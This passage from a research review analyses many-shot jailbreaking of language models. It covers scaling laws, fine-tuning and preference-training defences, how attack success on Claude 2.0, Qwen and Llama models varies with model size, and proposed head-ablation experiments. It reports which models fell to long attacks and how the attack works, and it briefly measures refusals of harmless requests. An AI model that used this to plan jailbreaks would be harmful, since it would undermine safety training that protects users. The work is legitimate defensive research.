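Many internal mechanisms could produce the same values of b and γ, so a good fit to a model's answers also does not identify the components that produce them. Removing components could help connect these values to a mechanism. If function-vector heads carry the evidence from the demonstrations, removing them should lower γ and leave b mostly unchanged. Removing the refusal direction should raise b with little change in γ.

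Bigelow and colleagues made steering vectors from prompts with different numbers of demonstrations and scaled them all to the same length. The vectors from prompts with demonstrations had weaker effects than those from prompts without any, and their direction changed sharply once the prompt contained a demonstration. This suggests that demonstrations and steering can have additive effects on the answer without moving the model's state in the same direction.

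### Fine-tuning that flattened the curve

When Ackerman and Panickssery trained a model on the attack, they got a different result from Anil and colleagues. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on about 4,000 examples. Some were attacks followed by a refusal, or by a polite reply when the demonstrations showed an assistant insulting the user. Half of the attacks marked the speakers with made-up labels, as an attacker might do to get past a filter that removes the standard ones. The other examples were ordinary conversations and number-sequence tasks, included to preserve the model's other abilities.

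The table gives the slopes for attacks with made-up labels. A negative slope means harmful answers become more likely as the number of demonstrations grows, and a positive slope means they become less likely.

| Test | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, first set | −0.022 | −0.013 |
| Harmful requests, second set | −0.003 | +0.003 |
| Harmful requests, third set | −0.007 | +0.001 |
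| Insults | −0.013 | +0.005 |

The slope changed sign in three of the four tests. It stayed clearly negative on the first set of harmful requests, even though that set came from the same source as the training attacks. Ackerman and Panickssery estimate that the fine-tuned model would start giving harmful answers on this set at around 256 demonstrations, which would require a prompt about four times as long as the model could accept.

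Fine-tuning also improved the model's replies. In the longest attacks with standard labels, two other language models judged 3% to 4% of its replies on the insults test appropriate before fine-tuning and 97% to 100% after. On the three sets of harmful requests, the share rose from 54–79% to 96–99%. With made-up labels, the original model already replied appropriately at least 99% of the time on those three sets, even though its slopes there were negative. A slope therefore has to be read together with the starting level.

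Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the difference from the earlier study to the made-up labels in their training data. They report that a model fine-tuned without these labels did not generalise beyond its training set. Prompt length may also have contributed. They trained on attacks with up to 65 demonstrations and tested with at most 48, whereas Anil and colleagues tested with up to three times as many demonstrations as in training. The flatter curves therefore cover only lengths within the training range. Ackerman and Panickssery acknowledge that the protection might weaken in attacks too long to test within their limit of 8,192 tokens, and suggest that training on longer attacks might solve the problem if it did.

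The fine-tuning did not noticeably weaken ordinary in-context learning. In one test, the fine-tuned model learned to label rows of ones and zeros as odd or even from examples alone, just as well as the original did. It also refused fewer harmless requests that looked dangerous. The main drawback was in long, ordinary conversations, where both judges preferred the original model's style.

This eases the worry that blocking the attack would damage in-context learning, although the result comes from one simple task and the training data included similar ones. It does not show that the attack and ordinary in-context learning use separate circuits. The model may have learned to treat each harmful answer in a series as further evidence of an attack, and so as a reason to refuse. This would explain the positive slopes, which a change in the prior can't, and the heads that process the demonstrations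 could still function as before. Researchers could test this by comparing the outputs of function-vector heads before and after the fine-tuning.

Steering was less selective. Ackerman and Panickssery tried to stop the attack with vectors meant to mark which text came from the user and which from the assistant. Every version either was too weak to stop it or also disrupted ordinary in-context learning. This could mean that the attack and in-context learning share some mechanisms, or only that the steering changed the model's state enough to disrupt its behavior in general.

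### OLMo before and after preference training

Training also changed the effect of demonstrations in OLMo 3.1 32B, whose developers released versions from successive stages. Dai and Patel used these versions to find out when harmless demonstrations stopped making the model more likely to answer harmful requests. At each stage, they combined 8, 16 or 32 harmful demonstrations with varying numbers of harmless ones and fitted the same formula as in their main experiment. The last column of the table shows how adding 31 harmless demonstrations changes the odds of compliance, again assuming natural logarithms.

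| Latest training stage | Coefficient for harmless demonstrations | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | +0.092 | 1.38 |
| Direct preference optimisation | −0.011 (not significant) | 0.96 |
| Reinforcement learning | −0.012 (not significant) | 0.96 |

After supervised fine-tuning alone, the 31 harmless demonstrations would raise a 50% compliance rate to about 58%. The model behaved as though the demonstrations taught a general task of answering any request. This effect disappeared after preference optimisation. The final stage, reinforcement learning, lowered compliance further but did not change the response to harmless demonstrations, much as training in the 2024 study had raised the intercept without changing the exponent.

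A lower prior on compliance can't easily explain the effect of preference optimisation, because harmless demonstrations should then have kept raising the odds of compliance from the new starting point. Preference optimisation may have this effect because it uses rejected replies as well as preferred ones. If the rejected replies included compliant answers to harmful requests, the training could have taught the model to distinguish those requests from ordinary ones. Supervised fine-tuning, which only gives the model replies to imitate, may teach that distinction less clearly.

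Dai and Patel describe a change in behaviour and leave its internal cause open. The result comes from a single model family, and the training stages differed in data as well as method, so preference optimisation itself may not be responsible. The comparison also used harmless demonstrations, while a standard many-shot jailbreak uses harmful ones. Comparing the coefficient for harmful demonstrations across the same three stages would show whether training also reduced their effect.

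## Whether larger models need fewer demonstrations, and what that shows

In their 2024 experiments, Anil and colleagues attacked models of five sizes from the Claude 2.0 family, all fine-tuned with reinforcement learning, and fitted a power law to the results for each size. Larger models had larger exponents and tended to need fewer demonstrations to reach a given probability of success. Safety training barely changed the exponent.

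If larger models need fewer harmful demonstrations, that looks like evidence for the task-representation account. Larger models are often better at learning ordinary tasks from demonstrations, so an attack that uses the same mechanism should need fewer demonstrations to work on them. Passive dilution depends on how a model divides its attention over a long prompt, which gives no obvious reason for larger models to be more vulnerable.

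### The evidence from the Claude 2.0 family

The published evidence for the trend is thin. Anil and colleagues label model sizes only from "tiny" to "huge" and give neither parameter counts nor exponents, so readers cannot work out how quickly the exponent grows with size. They also claim only that the attack is "often" more effective on larger models.

The paper doesn't name the test behind its plot of the size trend either. The plot marks negative log-likelihoods of 0.1 and 1, whereas full written answers to harmful requests have values in the hundreds elsewhere in the paper, so the test was probably one of the sets of yes/no questions about personality traits. A negative log-likelihood of 1 corresponds to a probability of about 37%, so these models may have been fairly likely to give the harmful answer from the start. A trend on such questions might not hold for requests that a model firmly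 refuses. The text refers readers to an appendix for results on insults, but that appendix covers psychopathy questions and two ordinary tasks.

Still, size stands out because several other changes barely changed the slope. On the insults test, swapping the speaker labels, translating them or replacing them with "Question" and "Answer" changed the intercept but not the slope. Slopes were also similar across the four categories of harmful requests, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because long answers have a high floor that can hide differences between exponents.

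### What a larger exponent does

Suppose the floor K is zero, and an attacker wants to bring the negative log-likelihood down from a starting level C to a target T. Setting C·n^(−α) equal to T and solving for the number of demonstrations gives

n = (C/T)^(1/α)

The table uses a starting level of 4, which corresponds to a probability of about 2% for the harmful answer.

| Exponent | Demonstrations for T = 1 (probability 37%) | Demonstrations for T = 0.5 (probability 61%) |
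|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 256 | 4,096 |
| 0.5 | 16 | 64 |
| 1 | 4 | 8 |

Doubling the exponent reduces the required number of demonstrations to its square root. The reduction is therefore greatest for the models that are hardest to attack, and a modest increase in the exponent could make an attack that needs thousands of demonstrations fit in an ordinary prompt.

A larger model could also start at a higher level because it refuses more firmly. For example, a small model might have a starting level of 4 and an exponent of 0.25, and a large one a starting level of 8 and an exponent of 0.5. The large model would resist better until the two curves cross at 16 demonstrations, and worse after that. It would reach the target of 1 after 64 demonstrations, while the small model would take 256. A safety test with only a handful of demonstrations would therefore rate the large model as more resistant,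 even though it is less resistant to longer attacks.

### Ordinary tasks with a fixed exponent

The same study contains evidence against a general rule that larger models learn faster from demonstrations. Anil and colleagues also tested four models from a family older than Claude 2.0, with up to 52 billion parameters. They used TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A single formula, which they call a double scaling law, fitted all four sizes on each task:

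negative log-likelihood = Cₙ·(1 + n/n₀)^(−αₙ) + C_N·(1 + N/N₀)^(−α_N)

Here n is the number of demonstrations and N is the number of parameters. The first term is the bounded power law described earlier. The second term replaces the constant floor K with a quantity that shrinks as the model grows. In this formula, a larger model has a lower curve, but the exponent for demonstrations, αₙ, is the same at every size.

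A lower curve is enough to reduce the number of demonstrations a model needs, and it can also make the model appear to learn faster. In the following hypothetical example, both models follow the curve 8·n^(−0.5) plus a floor, which is 6 for the small model and 1 for the large one.

| Demonstrations | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 9 |
| 4 | 10 | 5 |
| 16 | 8 | 3 |
| 64 | 7 | 2 |

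The small model needs 64 demonstrations to reach a value of 7, while the large model needs two. On logarithmic axes, a straight line from the first value to the last has a slope of 0.17 for the small model and 0.36 for the large one, although both have an exponent of 0.5. Fitting a power law without a floor would therefore make the large model appear to learn faster.

This error is less likely on yes/no questions, where the floor can be close to zero. The double scaling law also failed on the psychopathy questions, the test in this group that most resembles an attack. The exponent may therefore really depend on model size on those questions, but the failure alone doesn't establish that, because the law also assumes that Cₙ and n₀ are the same for every model and would fail if either varied with size.

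These results weaken the analogy between the attack and ordinary in-context learning. If both used the same mechanism, model size should affect them similarly. But in the older family, the exponent did not change with size on the two ordinary tasks, and the same formula did not work for the psychopathy questions. The difference could come from the longer answers in the ordinary tasks, or from how each model's training affected its answers about personality.

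### How much a model learns from each example

Arora and colleagues estimated the efficiency coefficient κ, which scales the evidence from each demonstration, for small transformers with 1 to 16 layers and 8 to 114 million parameters. The models trained on artificial text with roughly equal compute. Only those with at least three layers learned from demonstrations on this task. Longer demonstrations raised κ, especially in the larger models.

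If this pattern holds for chat models, attacks on larger ones should be faster, because demonstrations of harmful compliance are often hundreds of tokens long. But the largest of these models was far smaller than any current chat model, and the text they learned lacked the meaning that a harmful request has.

Larger models also needed more fine-tuning to suppress four of their five tasks, because the prior probability of those tasks fell more slowly. Giving every model in a family the same amount of safety training might therefore leave the larger ones with a higher prior for harmful compliance.

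The comparison depends on how researchers match the models' training. In a second version of the experiment, all the models trained for the same number of steps, which left the small ones undertrained. The one-layer model's loss on new text was 1.83, compared with 1.48 when all the models trained with equal compute. The 16-layer model's loss was 1.33 either way. In this second version, fine-tuning appeared to change what small models had learned much faster than it changed large ones, but Arora and colleagues attribute most of this difference to the undertraining. Undertrained small models can also distort studies that compare attacks across model sizes.

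Their tests on real models don't settle the question. They tabulate the efficiency for only one of the seven instruction-tuned models, Llama 3.1 8B, and their law fitted most of the jailbreak results too poorly to give reliable estimates for each model size.

### Open models of different sizes

Open-weight models can be compared by size because their sizes are known, but the results show no consistent trend. Kim and colleagues tested three sizes from each of two families released in 2024. The table gives the success rate with 512 harmful demonstrations (about 128,000 tokens) and a neutral instruction.

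| Family | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (7B, 14B, 72B) | 92% | 22% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 and 3.2 (3B, 8B, 70B) | 0% | 0% | 78% |

The largest model was the most vulnerable in the Llama family and the least vulnerable in the Qwen family. Qwen 2.5 1.5B, tested separately, levelled off at a success rate of about 40% in prompts of around 32,000 tokens, so vulnerability doesn't simply fall with size among the Qwen models either.

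The ranking of model sizes by vulnerability can also change with the number of demonstrations, so comparing models at only one number can't show which learns faster. With an adversarial instruction, Qwen 2.5 14B was the most vulnerable of the three main Qwen models up to 64 demonstrations, but the 7B model was by far the most vulnerable at 512.

These rates also can't be converted into exponents. In Llama 3.1 70B, nearly all the rise came with the last doubling of the number of demonstrations, and in the smaller Llama models success stayed at zero. Kim and colleagues counted harmful replies instead of fitting the negative log-likelihood for each model size, so their results could miss a difference in the rate of learning. The Qwen results are therefore strong evidence against the claim that larger models are always easier to attack, but only weak evidence against larger exponents in larger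 models.

Kim and colleagues also describe larger models as more vulnerable to meaningless text. With their longest prompts, this was true of the Llama family, where only the 70B model often complied, but not of the Qwen family, where the 72B model was the least vulnerable. The text contained no task to learn, so in the Llama family larger size went with greater vulnerability to length itself.

Comparisons between developers are even harder to interpret. Dai and Patel found that GPT-OSS-20B resisted demonstrations much better than both smaller and larger models, so training and design can matter more than size. The greater vulnerability of larger models also isn't specific to demonstrations. *Turning Logic Against Itself* (2025) reports that larger models in several families were more vulnerable to a jailbreak that exploits their reasoning.

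### Demonstrations that contradict what a model has learned

Ordinary tasks such as mathematics are an imperfect comparison for jailbreaking, because their demonstrations support what the model would do anyway, while harmful demonstrations have to overcome a trained preference. A classification task with reversed labels, similar to the false labels described earlier, is a closer comparison because the rule in the prompt conflicts with the meaning of the words.

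*Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) tested several model families on demonstrations with reversed labels. The test questions kept their correct labels, so a model that fully adopted the reversed rule would score 0%, while one that guessed between two labels would score about 50%. The ability to score below 50% emerged with scale, but GPT-3 models fell only to about 50% even when all the demonstrations had reversed labels. They could stop relying on the labels' normal meanings but could not adopt the opposite ones.

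Small models released since then appear to have the same limitation. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) found that they could not adopt reversed labels, and cites earlier work in which small models often failed to do so even with hundreds of demonstrations. The limit may not be absolute, though. In experiments by Halawi and colleagues, GPT-J increasingly chose the wrong labels used in its demonstrations, despite having only 6 billion parameters.

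These results support the argument from size better than TruthfulQA and GSM8K do. If larger models more readily override a word's normal meaning to follow a prompt's demonstrations, they may also more readily stop refusing. Refusal differs, however, because developers train models specifically to keep refusing under pressure.

Both training and size affect this ability. Earlier work found that instruction tuning made models worse at following reversed labels. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) addressed this by fine-tuning models on tasks whose normal labels had been replaced with arbitrary symbols. At every size tested, these models followed reversed labels much better than instruction-tuned ones did, although their training had included no reversed labels. On average, they did at least as well as models with no instruction tuning. Two chat models of different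 sizes could therefore respond differently to contrary demonstrations because their developers trained them differently.

### From the trend to a mechanism

The argument for the task-representation account relies on the assumptions that larger models learn better from demonstrations, that the attack speeds up for this reason, and that passive dilution would not produce the same trend. The evidence that larger models learn better is good when labels are reversed, but mixed on how fast they learn ordinary tasks. The evidence for the other two assumptions is weaker.

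A larger model could need fewer demonstrations because it starts closer to complying. Suppose a small model's log-odds of compliance start at −13.8 and rise by 0.1 with each demonstration, as in the earlier example. It needs 138 demonstrations to become as likely to comply as to refuse. A large model that starts at −6.9 after the same safety training, and gains the same 0.1 per demonstration, needs 69.

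This difference in starting points can also look like a difference in exponents. While compliance is unlikely, the negative log-likelihood of complying is close to the log-odds with the sign reversed. After 30 demonstrations it is about 10.8 in the small model and 3.9 in the large one. Each further demonstration lowers both values by 0.1, which is a larger proportion of the large model's value. On logarithmic axes, the local slopes at that point are 0.28 and 0.77, so the large model seems to learn almost three times as fast, although each demonstration adds the same evidence in both models. The fine-tuning results of Arora and colleagues make such a difference in starting points plausible. All the Claude 2.0 models had reinforcement learning, but we cannot check whether the trend arose this way without their starting levels and exponents.

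Passive dilution is compatible with larger models being either more or less vulnerable than smaller ones. In the earlier example with 50,000 other tokens, raising the gap Δ between the attention scores from 4 to 6 would increase the safety-relevant tokens' share of attention from 1.1% to 7.5%. If larger models have sharper attention, dilution should affect them less. The opposite could happen if the heads that contribute to refusal in a large model had learned to do so only in short prompts. A larger model may also remain coherent in very long prompts, where a smaller one breaks down and gives no usable answer, harmful or otherwise. Either of these last two possibilities might help explain why meaningless text was so effective against Llama 3.1 70B and so ineffective against the smaller Llama models.

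Even if in-context learning caused the trend, that wouldn't show that function vectors are the mechanism. Larger models might be better at copying a compliant opening with induction heads, or at inferring the character of the assistant in the demonstrations. They might also take more evidence from each example, as in the law of Arora and colleagues, which doesn't specify any internal components. All these explanations predict that attacks will need fewer demonstrations on models that learn better from their prompts. Yin and Steinhardt found that function-vector heads matter more in larger models, which makes it more plausible that those heads play a role, but they tested only harmless tasks and models of up to 7 billion parameters.

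The averaging model, the most explicit mathematical version of the task-representation account, doesn't predict the trend, because its exponent is 1 at every model size. It can produce a similar trend if the start-of-sequence token has less weight in larger models, but the trend then gives the averaging model little support, because the fit depends on an extra assumption.

### How far the trend should move a reader

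The size trend is weak evidence that demonstrations act through some form of in-context learning. Suppose the trend in the Claude 2.0 models had a 60% chance of appearing if the attack works through in-context learning, and a 40% chance if it works through dilution alone. The trend is then 1.5 times as likely under the first explanation, so a reader who gave that explanation a 50% chance should raise it to 60%. These figures are a matter of judgement, but a much larger ratio would be hard to defend when the Qwen and Llama results point in opposite directions.

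The trend is almost no evidence for whether models are using function vectors or another form of in-context learning. It is also a limited guide to current models, since the Claude 2.0 family dates from 2023 and the Qwen and Llama models from 2024. Developers have since changed both safety training and the handling of long prompts.

Researchers still need to measure how removing function-vector heads changes the trend. They would need models of several sizes from one family, trained as similarly as possible. For each size, they would measure how quickly harmful demonstrations raise the log-odds of compliance, then repeat the test after removing function-vector heads, and again after removing induction heads instead. Each time, they would protect the top heads of the other kind, as Yin and Steinhardt did. Removing random heads would show how much of any change came from general damage. A run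 with meaningless text of the same length as the demonstrations would measure the effect of length.

| Cause of the size trend | Meaningless text instead of demonstrations | Function-vector heads removed | Induction heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function-vector heads | Trend disappears | Trend shrinks | Trend remains |
| Induction heads | Trend disappears | Trend remains | Trend shrinks |
| Passive dilution | Trend remains | Trend remains | Trend remains |

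Log-odds are a better measure here than the slope of the negative log-likelihood, because that slope also depends on how likely a model is to comply at the start. Running the same tests on each model before its safety training would help to separate the two remaining explanations. If the larger models already gained more from each demonstration, they would be faster learners. If the sizes differed only after safety training, it would be more likely that the training had affected them unequally.
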